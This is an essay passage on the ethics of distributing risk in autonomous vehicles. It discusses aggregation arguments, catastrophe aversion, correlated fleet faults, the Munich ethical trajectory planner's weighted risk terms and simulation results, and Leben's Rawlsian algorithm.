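Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses this to argue against partial aggregation, the view that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but no number of migraines can. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, reconstructs the argument with three cases. Wu uses an unspecified "zillion" for the numbers, but 100 million is enough.

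1. Someone has a headache. You can cure it by snapping your fingers, with a one in 100 million chance of killing a stranger. Snapping seems permissible, just as it is permissible to drive to the pharmacy for aspirin.
2. A hundred million people have headaches. Snapping your fingers cures them all but kills one random person out of another 100 million. This seems wrong if no number of headaches can outweigh a life.
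3. You walk down a corridor with 100 million buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives a different stranger one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets. At the end somebody draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

Pressing any one button is just like snapping your fingers in the first case, so you may press each of them. But pressing them all has the same result as snapping your fingers in the second case, which was supposed to be wrong. Horton concludes that we should accept full aggregation, which implies that enough headaches outweigh a death.

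An ex ante contractualist can escape this version by rejecting the second judgement. Each stranger's risk is only one in 100 million, which grounds a weaker complaint than a certain headache does. The difficulty returns if every ticket goes to the same stranger. Each press still adds only one in 100 million to her risk, so an ex ante contractualist who looks at one press at a time must allow it. After the last press, she is certain to die. Frick's decomposition test doesn't help, because it rules out policies that contain an unjustifiable step, and here every step passes. An ex ante contractualist therefore needs a rule about which of a person's risks to add together before comparing complaints.

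Wu replies that Horton's argument has little to do with risk. The same trouble arises on a view where 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. Suppose you have to choose whom to save on three successive days, and everyone lives on a different island:

- On Monday, you can save two lives or 40 arms.
- On Tuesday, you can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers.
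- On Wednesday, you can save 3,200 fingers or one life.

On this view, you should take the second option each day, which would save 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life in total. Taking the first option each day would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu thinks the puzzle comes from combining two ways of making a series of choices. On the immediate perspective, you consider only the effects of the current choice. On the planning perspective, you compare whole series of choices and follow the best one. Horton uses the immediate perspective to argue that each button press is permissible, and the planning perspective to argue that the result is wrong. A partial aggregationist can avoid the contradiction by using only one perspective.

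Horton objects to both perspectives. The immediate perspective implies that you should save everyone in the first group if you could do so on Monday, and it is odd that spreading the choice over three days should reverse the answer. The planning perspective has the odd implication that if your heart is weak and you may not live until Tuesday, what you should do for Monday's islanders depends on your health. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective, so neither will persuade someone who has already chosen one.

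This is probably the best reply available, but a car manufacturer can hardly use it to defend the immediate perspective. The manufacturer writes one rule and knows roughly how many times its cars will apply it, so it is already planning for the whole series of encounters and can't justify the rule by considering each one separately.

But if we judge whole policies, the answer may depend on the policy's size. Steuwer shows this with a case about polluted groundwater in California. Unless the authorities treat the water, all forty million residents will lose a little finger. The treatment gives each resident an independent one-in-forty-million chance of dying. The chance that it kills somebody is 63% across the state, but only slightly above 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by these chances might have to forbid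 the state to treat the water but allow every county of that size to do so, although each resident faces the same choice between losing a finger and a tiny risk of death. By the same reasoning, a car company could make its software permissible by dividing its fleet among a hundred subsidiaries.

A rule that adds up the harms on both sides doesn't have this problem. Suppose a car could remove the risk in each encounter by slowing down, which would delay its passenger by two seconds. For the pedestrian, a one in 100 million chance of losing forty years of life is an expected loss of about 13 seconds. So in a single encounter, the pedestrian stands to lose more than six times as much time as the passenger. Over a billion encounters, slowing down delays passengers by about 63 years in total and saves about 400 years of life, which is the same ratio. The comparison therefore gives the same answer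 at any scale, provided the designer doesn't round the risk down to zero while still counting the two seconds.

Lazar tries to keep some limits on aggregation without this dependence on scale. He asks how much one person would have to accept to spare others an expected harm. Nobody has to accept a headache to spare a stranger a one in 10,000 risk of death, so people with headaches keep a claim to a cure that imposes such a risk. If we repeat the choice 10,000 times, with a new stranger at risk each time, the cures will cause one death on average. Anyone would have to accept a headache to prevent that, so the people with headaches lose their claims. If there are enough headaches, the strangers have no claims either, because each faces such a small risk. Once nobody has a claim, we minimise the total expected harm, which will usually mean curing the headaches, as before.

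This rule is consistent across the series, but only because it adds up everybody's harms when the numbers are large, which for a fleet would be most of the time. It could also let us spare one person a 50% risk of death when we could have prevented 99 expected deaths among people at much lower risk. Lazar finds this fault serious and revises the rule because of it. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues instead that no single way of modelling risk suits every case. He would judge people by their prospects when their claims don't conflict at the time of the decision.

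### Equal risks and larger accidents

So far only expected deaths and each person's share of the risk have mattered. Two policies can match on both and still differ in how many people die together. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid large accidents. Two people with independent risks of death are enough to derive the result. One policy sets their risks at 0.2 and 0, and the other sets both at 0.1.

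| Risks of death | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Equalising the risks makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies, but it creates a 1% chance that both people die. Let b₁ be how bad it is for one person to die and b₂ how bad it is for both to die. The expected badness is 0.20b₁ for the unequal policy and 0.18b₁ + 0.01b₂ for the equal one. The equal policy is better only if b₂ is less than 2b₁, that is, if the second death adds less badness than the first.

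Someone who is averse to catastrophes must think the opposite. Such a person would rather have a 20% chance of one death than a 10% chance of two, which means that 0.20b₁ is less than 0.10b₂, and so b₂ is more than 2b₁. Nobody can consistently hold both preferences. For any independent risks *p* and *q*, the expected badness is

(p + q)b₁ + pq(b₂ − 2b₁).

If the sum of the two risks is fixed, only the product pq can change, and it is largest when the risks are equal. If two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one, the second term disappears and leaves the expected number of deaths, so that measure doesn't favour equal risks.

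Keeney's result assumes that the policies are alike in other respects, such as the benefits they bring, and that we rank them by expected utility, where utility depends only on the number of deaths. It also assumes that the individual risks are independent, which is often untrue of large accidents.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, give an example in which sharing a risk equally doesn't make a large accident more likely. A country has two cities with fifty residents each. A hurricane has a 20% chance of destroying one of them, and each is equally likely to be hit. The government can protect one city completely, which leaves everyone in the other with a 10% risk, or divide its emergency budget and give all one hundred people a 5% risk. Because everyone in a city lives or dies together, both options carry a 10% chance that fifty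 people die and a 90% chance that nobody does.

In another of their examples, four passengers are on a sinking ship with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the seats, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four get in, with a 50% chance that the boat sinks and kills them all. Either way, each passenger has a 50% risk of dying and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who is averse to catastrophes would draw lots, because that rules out four deaths.

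Fleurbaey offers a reason to prefer the shared gamble. According to Adler and colleagues, he argues that for the same expected number of deaths, a larger accident can be better because it leaves less inequality afterwards. If all four passengers live or die together, none of them ends up worse off than the others. By this reasoning, reducing risks that strike people separately may matter more than reducing a risk that would strike everyone at once. His formula does rank two people sharing the same fate above a coin flip that saves one of them.

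This defence of spreading risk works best when everyone we count is at risk. If a faulty update killed a thousand car passengers in one night, everybody else would still be alive, so there would be little gain in equality. The more unaffected people we count, the closer Fleurbaey's formula comes to ex post prioritarianism, under which it makes no difference who dies with whom. Adler and colleagues show that the same is true of the utilitarian sum and ex ante prioritarianism. Under all three, one certain death among *N* people is exactly as bad as a one in *N* chance that all of them die.

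Contractualism doesn't offer much protection against mass accidents either. Steuwer adds a case called Gas to Otsuka's three comet cases. Releasing a gas over California has a one in forty million chance of killing all forty million residents and otherwise harms nobody. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as in the other cases, so an ex ante contractualist treats the gas like the roulette wheel that is certain to kill one person. On the ex post rule that Steuwer constructs, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 10 against the wheel but only 0.00000025 against the gas. The rule would therefore forbid killing one Californian for the sake of Bob Johnson's leg but permit a small risk of killing everyone in the state.

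In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) explains that the rule goes wrong because it is based on the strength of the worst-off person's complaint, regardless of how many others would share it. He considers counting everyone's claims in each possible outcome, but argues that this leads to a dilemma over which claims we may add together.

Another argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that a death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. Steuwer makes this point against Victor Tadros, who thinks we should prefer a 75% chance that somebody dies, including a 25% chance that two people do, to one certain death. Tadros in effect gives the second death less weight, but the point applies equally to anyone who gives it more.

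People who fear catastrophes can accept this point if they are worried about the further losses that catastrophes cause. A crash that kills a whole family leaves nobody to bring up their cousins' children who depended on them, and a town that loses all its doctors at once is worse off than one that loses them over thirty years. These harms fall on particular people, so we can count them without treating anyone's death as worse than another's. Shared deaths may also be less bad in one way. Gajdos and colleagues argue that most people would rather not die alone, and that two policies can give each person the same risk and each possible death toll the same probability, yet differ in who might die alone. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) includes loss of life, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the final outcome in one model, so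 that a decision-maker can see how weighting them differently would change the choice.

### What people say they prefer

Two years after Keeney's paper, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) tested which of the conflicting preferences people have. Participants compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of *N* with an independent one-in-*N* risk of death for each member. A majority preferred the certain death, as catastrophe aversion predicts.

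This is a rather weak test of attitudes to mass accidents, because when *N* is large, the independent risks work like the guns over California and will almost never kill more than five people. Some people may also have preferred the certain loss because they dislike uncertainty. Still, the result suggests that most people don't share Tadros's preference for an option that might kill nobody.

Later studies mostly suggest otherwise. Adler and colleagues conclude that the public doesn't support spending more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one, citing work by Jones-Lee and Loomes in 1995 on transport safety, by Covey and colleagues in 2010 on rail safety, and by Rheinberger in 2010. Several government agencies nevertheless give large accidents extra weight. People do tend to perceive a technology as riskier if it could kill many at once. This is compatible with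 their views on spending, since a person can be more frightened of plane crashes than car crashes and still think that public money should save as many lives as possible.

The surveys therefore give a designer little reason to give extra weight to deaths in a large accident. Ignoring such accidents would be even harder to justify, because a fault that could kill hundreds of people adds to the expected number of deaths even if it is very unlikely.

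### One fault in every car

Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently. One driver falling asleep at the wheel doesn't cause others to fall asleep. But cars that run the same software can all have the same fault, and a single event, such as an update or unusual weather, might trigger it in many of them at once.

The table describes a fleet of 10,000 cars with one passenger each. In each row, every passenger has a one in 10,000 risk of dying from a software failure within a year, so the expected number of deaths is one.

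| How the failures are connected | Chance of a year without deaths | Typical death toll otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Each car fails independently | 37% | 1 or 2 |
| A 1% chance of a fault that strikes 100 random cars at once | 99% | 100 |
| A 0.01% chance of a fault that strikes every car at once | 99.99% | 10,000 |

A planner that compares only individual risks, or only the expected total, can't distinguish these fleets. The company would also take much longer to learn from experience that the second and third are dangerous. If the cars fail independently, the chance of ten years without a death is about 0.005%, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence that the real risk is lower. If a fault strikes 100 cars at once, the chance of ten clean years is about 90%, even though the expected toll is still one death a year.

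*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends Keeney's result to risks that are connected in this way, and shows when more equality and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. In the two-person example, if each person has a 0.1 risk of death and the correlation between their fates is ρ, the chance that both die is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% if the risks are independent and 10% if the two people always share the same fate. Moving from unequal to equal independent risks added one percentage point to the chance of a double death, whereas perfect correlation between the equal risks adds another nine. A designer worried about mass accidents should therefore pay more attention to what the cars have in common than to how equally they share the risk.

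A fault can be present in a whole fleet without causing a mass accident. In May 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software could let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. Every car had the fault, but a car could crash only when it came to such a barrier, so the crashes happened separately. Shared software also made the remedy simpler, since one update could correct all the cars. A fault is more dangerous when its trigger reaches many cars before anyone can respond.

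Companies can limit the harm from such faults by releasing updates in stages. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing the fault that strikes one car in 100. If the company installs it in all 10,000 cars at once, everyone runs a one in 10,000 risk, and the fault, if present, would kill about 100 people. If the company starts with 1,000 cars and stops as soon as any of them fail, the fault would kill about ten. Expected deaths fall from 1 to about 0.1.

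The staged release distributes the risk less equally, because the first 1,000 passengers bear almost all of it. Updating all the cars at once would equalise the risks, but it would leave the first group's risk at one in 10,000 and raise the risk to the other 9,000 passengers. If the company chooses the first cars at random, everyone's risk before the draw is lower, at about one in 100,000.

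## A planner that weighs every road user's risk

Every formula so far has started from a list of known risks. A car has to estimate those risks from sensor data, then compare its options before the next decision is due. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023) describes software that does both. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives a fuller account and reports a second round of tests.

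### From many paths to one

The planner goes through the same cycle every tenth of a second.

1. It generates candidate paths for the next two seconds. Each combines a sideways shift with a target speed, so the candidates include braking, keeping the same speed and moving over by various amounts.
2. A neural network predicts where each of the other road users will be, using a map and up to two seconds of their past movement. For every tenth of a second, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution of probability around it.
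3. For each candidate, the planner works out how much of that probability falls within the car's own outline at the same moment. This is the collision probability.
4. It estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party and multiplies this harm by the collision probability.
5. It sorts the candidates into four validity levels. From worst to best, these contain paths that are physically impossible, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. Only candidates on the best level available go forward.
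6. It scores the remaining candidates and selects the one with the lowest score.
7. The car follows that path for one time step, and the cycle starts again.

A path has about twenty time steps, each with its own risk of hitting the same cyclist. These risks overlap heavily, so adding them would count one danger many times. The planner keeps only the highest risk, which Geisslinger describes as an approximation.

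The collision probabilities account only for uncertainty about where detected road users will go next, so a child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to any of the risks. The predicted distributions also spread past the edges of the road, into places a vehicle could never reach. Geisslinger points out that this leaves too little probability on the road itself, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision.

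### How the planner estimates harm

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision would change each party's velocity. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

Here α is the angle between their directions of travel, and the square root gives their relative speed. Suppose a 2,000 kg car collides with a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 5 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 2,000/2,090 × 5 = 4.8 metres per second, and the car's by 90/2,090 × 5 = 0.2. The cyclist's change in velocity is about 22 times the car's, and this ratio doesn't include the protection the car's passenger gets from a seat belt and the steel body.

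A second equation turns this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body to protect them. The same Δv gives a higher harm value for a vulnerable road user. For vehicles, c_area adjusts the harm value according to which side is hit.

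H is the probability that the collision causes at least a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a six-level medical scale. Multiplying H by the collision probability gives the chance of a serious injury on this path. H is 1 both for a collision that is certain to break someone's thigh bone and for one that is certain to kill them. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose not to judge whether death or a lifelong injury is worse. But giving both the same number is a judgement that they are equally bad, which matters when the planner compares a path that could kill a pedestrian with one that could break a driver's leg.

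The model leaves out age and gender, as the German ethics code requires. It also can't detect how many people are inside a vehicle, so a full bus has one risk value, just like a car with only a driver.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk can rule out a manoeuvre that the score alone would allow. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car is behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the time saved outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, the planner rejects every overtaking path and the car stays behind the scooter, although the planner has no written rule about overtaking or safe distances.

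If every candidate path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and lost time and chooses by the risk part of the score alone. The car therefore always has a path to follow, but the basis for choosing it changes abruptly at the limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose the limit of one in ten million only as an illustration. It is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each two-second path. An hour contains 1,800 of those, so a car that always drove at the limit would seriously injure somebody about once every 5,600 hours. As with the tiny risks in the fleet examples, limiting the risk of each path doesn't limit anyone's total risk. They leave the right value open, as a question about how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility.

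### Scoring the valid paths

The score of a valid path adds together costs for risk, lost time and discomfort. Apart from a term that gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, the risk part is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

Each *w* is a weight. With *n* risks on the list, the three terms are as follows.

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | The average risk |
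| Equality | J_E = sum of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs, divided by n(n − 1)/2 | The average difference between two people's risks |
| Maximin | J_M = (largest H)^γ | The worst harm that could happen, whatever its probability |

The first term is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of risks. The second is an ex ante measure because it compares people's prospects, so a coin toss between killing Ann and killing Bob counts as perfectly equal. The third depends only on how badly somebody could fare.

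Suppose one path gives three people the risks (0.001, 0.001, 0.010) and another gives each of them 0.005.

| | Unequal path | Equal path |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the risks | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Total-risk term | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Equality term | 0.006 | 0 |

If we leave out maximin, the planner chooses the equal path when 0.004w_B + 0.006w_E is more than 0.005w_B, which means the equality weight must exceed one sixth of the total-risk weight. An ex ante contractualist would also choose the equal path, though only just, because the third person's risk is 0.005 higher on the unequal path, while each of the others' risk is only 0.004 higher on the equal one.

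The same two terms decide the lane example. If we count only the cyclist's and the passenger's risks, moving towards the cyclist lowers their average from 2.1 to 2.05 but raises the difference between them from 0.6 to 2.3. The car therefore stays in the centre if the equality weight is more than about 3% of the total-risk weight. Maximin doesn't affect the choice, because the worst possible harm is 0.8 in both positions.

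A large equality weight can also make the planner reject a path that is safer for one person and no riskier for anyone else. With risks of (0.001, 0.001, 0.010) again, removing the first person's risk completely without changing the others' would lower the average risk by 0.00033 but raise the average difference by 0.00067, because the gap between the first person and the other two would grow. With a weight of 1 on both terms, the score would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0103, so the planner would reject the change. Even if the other two risks fell by 0.00001 each, the safer path would still have the worse score. Rejecting it violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which almost everyone in the earlier debates would accept in a case this simple.

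The problem arises whenever the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, however many risks are on the list. Someone who wants the planner to share risks more equally can therefore raise the equality weight only to that limit before the planner starts to penalize making the safest person safer.

### Where each term goes wrong

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several terms because they think each one fails on its own. They illustrate the problem with the total-risk term by comparing two options. In the first, one person has a 50% chance of a harm of 1 and the other is safe. In the second, each person has a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 in the first option and 0.6 in the second, so minimising it means choosing the first and putting all the risk on one person. Many people would rather share the risk and avoid the worst injury.

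The equality term can fail far more badly. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) imagine two options for the same two people. In the first, both are certain to die. In the second, one has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and the other is safe. The difference between their risks is zero in the first option and 0.0001 in the second, so a planner that used only the equality term would choose the two deaths.

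The 2021 paper also applies the terms to the trolley problem, with a car in place of the trolley. Minimising total risk means killing one person rather than five. Maximin gives a tie, since the worst harm is 1 either way. The paper reports that equality also gives a tie. If the one dies, that person's harm differs by 1 from that of each of the five survivors, for a total of 5. If the five die, the harm to each differs by 1 from that of the lone survivor, which again totals 5.

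But the paper also says that the car's own risk should be counted, and in this example the passenger is unharmed. With the passenger included, killing one person gives 1 × 6 = 6 and killing five gives 5 × 2 = 10, so the tie disappears and equality favours killing one. As with Fleurbaey's rule, including someone whom the decision doesn't affect changes the result. Here the change favours saving more people, but only because the extra person is safe.

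Maximin doesn't account for probability. In another example from 2021, one option gives a single person a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves a large group unharmed. The other gives that person and everyone in the group a harm of 0.99 for certain. Maximin selects the second option, however large the group is, because 0.99 is less than 1.

The maximin term is also on a different scale from the others. Suppose every collision in the earlier three-person choice has a probability of 1.25%. A risk of 0.010 then means a harm of 0.8, and a risk of 0.005 means a harm of 0.4. Changing paths alters the total-risk term by 0.001 and the equality term by 0.006. Without the exponent γ, it would alter the maximin term by 0.4, so at equal weights the other two terms would hardly affect the choice.

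The exponent γ is meant to correct this. Harm values are below 1, so raising them to a high power shrinks them, and smaller values shrink proportionally more. If γ is 10, a harm of 0.8 becomes about 0.1, while a harm of 0.4 becomes about 0.0001. The term then depends strongly on differences between very severe injuries and barely at all on differences between moderate ones, so choosing γ is an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

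Combining the terms creates another problem because the first two are averages. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of risks so that the score stays in the same range however many people are nearby. Suppose a manoeuvre saves the passenger some time and adds 0.001 to one pedestrian's risk. With two risks on the list, the average rises by 0.0005. If the sensors also detect distant people who bring the list to twenty, it rises by only 0.00005. The time saved counts the same in both cases, so the planner could reject the manoeuvre on an otherwise empty street and accept it on a crowded one, even though the pedestrian faces the same danger. Using the sum for total risk would avoid this.

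### Weights from a survey

The 2022 paper gives every term the same weight in its test and calls for a social consensus on the final values. Geisslinger then tried to find better weights by asking people. The method borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose fair rules without knowing their own position. Participants in an online survey answered nine questions, each with two options for dividing risk between two strangers.

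In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The risks, calculated as probability times harm, are 0.48 and 0 in option A and 0.28 and 0.20 in option B, so both options total 0.48. B spreads the risk more equally, but its worst possible harm is 1, compared with 0.6 in A. Someone who picks B must therefore give equality more weight than maximin.

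Geisslinger had answers from 247 participants after removing people who clicked through too quickly. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three terms could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is good evidence that the terms capture something people care about, at least in simple cases with two strangers.

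The weights are less reliable. Most participants were young men, most of them German, and their answers varied widely. Geisslinger notes that an average of such different views is a compromise rather than a consensus.

A more basic problem is that the weights may not mean the same thing in traffic as they did in the survey. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, at which risks and harms are of similar size, and it applied no exponent to the maximin term. In traffic, the risks are thousands of times smaller, and the planner applies the exponent γ to the harms. Accepting a 35% weight for maximin in the survey therefore doesn't imply accepting it for the modified term.

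The survey weights avoid the worst effect of equal weights because they give equality less than a quarter of the weight of total risk. In a possible collision between the car and a cyclist, with the weights rounded to 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, the first two terms together multiply the cyclist's risk by 0.385 and the passenger's by 0.145. Reducing the cyclist's risk therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as reducing the passenger's by the same amount, as long as the cyclist remains in greater danger.

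### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems for researchers. Some reproduce recorded city, rural and motorway traffic, while others are artificial and deliberately dangerous. The results don't show how often such a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because CommonRoad scenarios can be very difficult. In a 2023 competition on the platform, the winning programs in the two phases solved only 36% and 50% of their scenarios.

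The other road users follow a fixed script and never react to the car, so a vehicle behind may run into the car when it slows down, even where a real driver would have braked. Assigning responsibility to these scripted road users would make little sense, so the team left out the responsibility term.

The 2022 paper compares three planners. One combines total risk, equality and maximin with equal weights. A selfish planner minimises only the risk to its own passenger, and a standard planner doesn't consider risk. For each planner, the paper separately examines the 100 highest risks to the car's own passenger, to all other road users, and to vulnerable road users. Nearly all the other risks were close to zero under every planner.

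Everybody's highest risks fell when the planner considered risk. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner left the passenger's highest risks about the same and clearly lowered those of other people, especially vulnerable road users. These users still faced higher risks than the passenger, because a collision would hurt them more.

The simulated accidents supported this less clearly. Other road users suffered about as much total harm with the combined planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

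Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey weights and gives exact figures. It adds up the harm values of all the collisions that happened in the 2,000 scenarios, and also tests each term separately. In the table, the figures for other vehicles are the totals for everyone outside the car minus those for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total harm |
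|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The largest improvement came from considering risk at all. The selfish planner nearly halved total harm and more than halved harm to people outside the car, because avoiding a collision protects both sides. Replacing it with the combined planner reduced the total by only another 0.33.

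That second step did change who was hurt. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm to the car's own passenger rose by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the increase for the passenger. The people in those vehicles had not chosen to travel in a self-driving car, which makes the shift harder to justify to them.

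The combined planner also did little better than the total-risk term alone, reducing harm to vulnerable road users by another 0.08 but increasing total harm by 0.31. Minimising total risk already protects cyclists quite well, because the harm model gives them higher values in a collision. The equality term alone protected them best but was much worse for the car's passenger. The maximin term alone was worse for vulnerable road users than the selfish planner, although it is supposed to protect whoever could be hurt most.

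None of these differences is very reliable, because a single severe collision can add almost 1 to the harm. One crash more or less could reverse the order of the three best planners, and even the fall of 1.91 for vulnerable road users might represent only two or three collisions. The risk estimates come from many more moments of driving, but they depend on the same model that the planner uses to choose its paths. They also differ from the accident results for the car's passenger, who had the lowest estimated risks but suffered most of the harm under the combined planner, largely because the car could also hit fixed objects or leave the road.

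Setting a maximum acceptable risk changed total harm more than the choice among the three best planners did. With a limit of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share stayed about the same. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to slowing down or stopping, which can cause accidents when nobody else reacts. That is plausible, but it means the simulation can't show where a real car's limit should be.

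Geisslinger also thinks the planner satisfies the German ethics commission's condition that programming may minimise the number of victims if it reduces everyone's risk equally. The accident figures don't support this, because some groups benefited much more than others. Compared with the standard planner, the combined one reduced harm by 23% for the car itself, 51% for other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users.

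### Do the principles belong together?

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner. They cite both sides of an old dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that doctors should balance four principles: respecting patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser object that no single theory underlies such principles, so they don't settle what a doctor should do when they conflict.

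That objection applies to the Munich planner in a modified form. Unlike a doctor's list of principles, a weighted sum always gives an answer when its terms conflict. But the answer depends on the weights, and none of the principles can justify them. A utilitarian would give equality no weight, while a follower of maximin would set the other two weights to zero. The only reason either has to accept 53.5%, 11.7% and 34.7% is that these are the average answers of 247 people.

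In a dissertation, Geisslinger offers a general defence against such objections. Philosophers look for complete and consistent theories, Geisslinger argues, whereas engineers try to improve on what already exists, and the planner is only a first suggestion. The European Commission's expert group also recommended using several shared principles rather than one. Each term gives an absurd answer in some case, so it may seem safer to let the others correct it.

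The first part of this defence is reasonable, since a car has to have some planner and the combined one did much better in the simulations than the standard one. The argument from absurd cases is weaker. It shows that each term fails alone, but their sum can fail too, because with equal weights it can still prefer a path on which everybody is in more danger. Combining principles works only if somebody also checks the combination against cases like these.

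Kirchmair and Paulo's later book suggests that they wouldn't consider the survey average sufficient. In a passage Hölzer quotes, they deny that morality is simply "what (the majority of) laypeople think is right". They also deny that philosophers can work it out without consulting anyone. On this approach, a survey could help choose the weights, but somebody would still have to defend the result with arguments.

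### From the simulator to the road

In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced in a press release, *Autonomous driving* (2023), that the team would test the software on the road in EDGAR, a Volkswagen van converted for research. When Geisslinger submitted the dissertation that October, installing the software in EDGAR was still future work. The public code last changed in July 2023, according to a March 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms' *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, an open-source software listing. The team could have continued working on a private copy, so it is unclear whether EDGAR has ever driven with the planner.

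Speed was one obstacle. Geisslinger timed the prototype on a single core of a laptop processor. Each candidate path took about 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 without the ethical assessment. A hundred candidates would take 270 milliseconds, and predicting the other road users' movements took another 85, but the planner needs a new path every 100 milliseconds. Nearly all the extra time went into estimating the risks rather than calculating the ethical terms. Since the planner can assess candidates in parallel, faster code and better hardware could probably make it fast enough.

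Other people's reactions are harder to account for. Real drivers brake when the car ahead slows down, and pedestrians may learn that a cautious car will stop if they step in front of it. These reactions would change the risks the planner is trying to distribute, but they can't occur in a simulation where everyone else follows a script.

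## Other ways to build risk sharing into a planner

In a weighted sum like the Munich planner's, a gain on one term can make up for a loss on another. Enough saved time, or enough small reductions in other people's risks, can therefore justify a large increase in one person's risk. Other planning rules forbid some of these trades.

### Raising the lowest chance of survival

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed such a rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He asks which manoeuvre self-interested people would agree to behind Rawls's veil of ignorance and, like Rawls, assumes they would use maximin. Unlike the Munich planner's maximin term, Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival, so it is ex ante.

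Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's paper, gives the example of a car with one passenger that can either slow down, but still hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
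| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Choose the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If there is a tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If no difference remains, choose at random.

The car therefore slows down, although this adds nearly three expected deaths. If we swap the 5% and the 1%, the car swerves. When the two figures are close, a small error in estimating them determines whether one person or four people will probably die.

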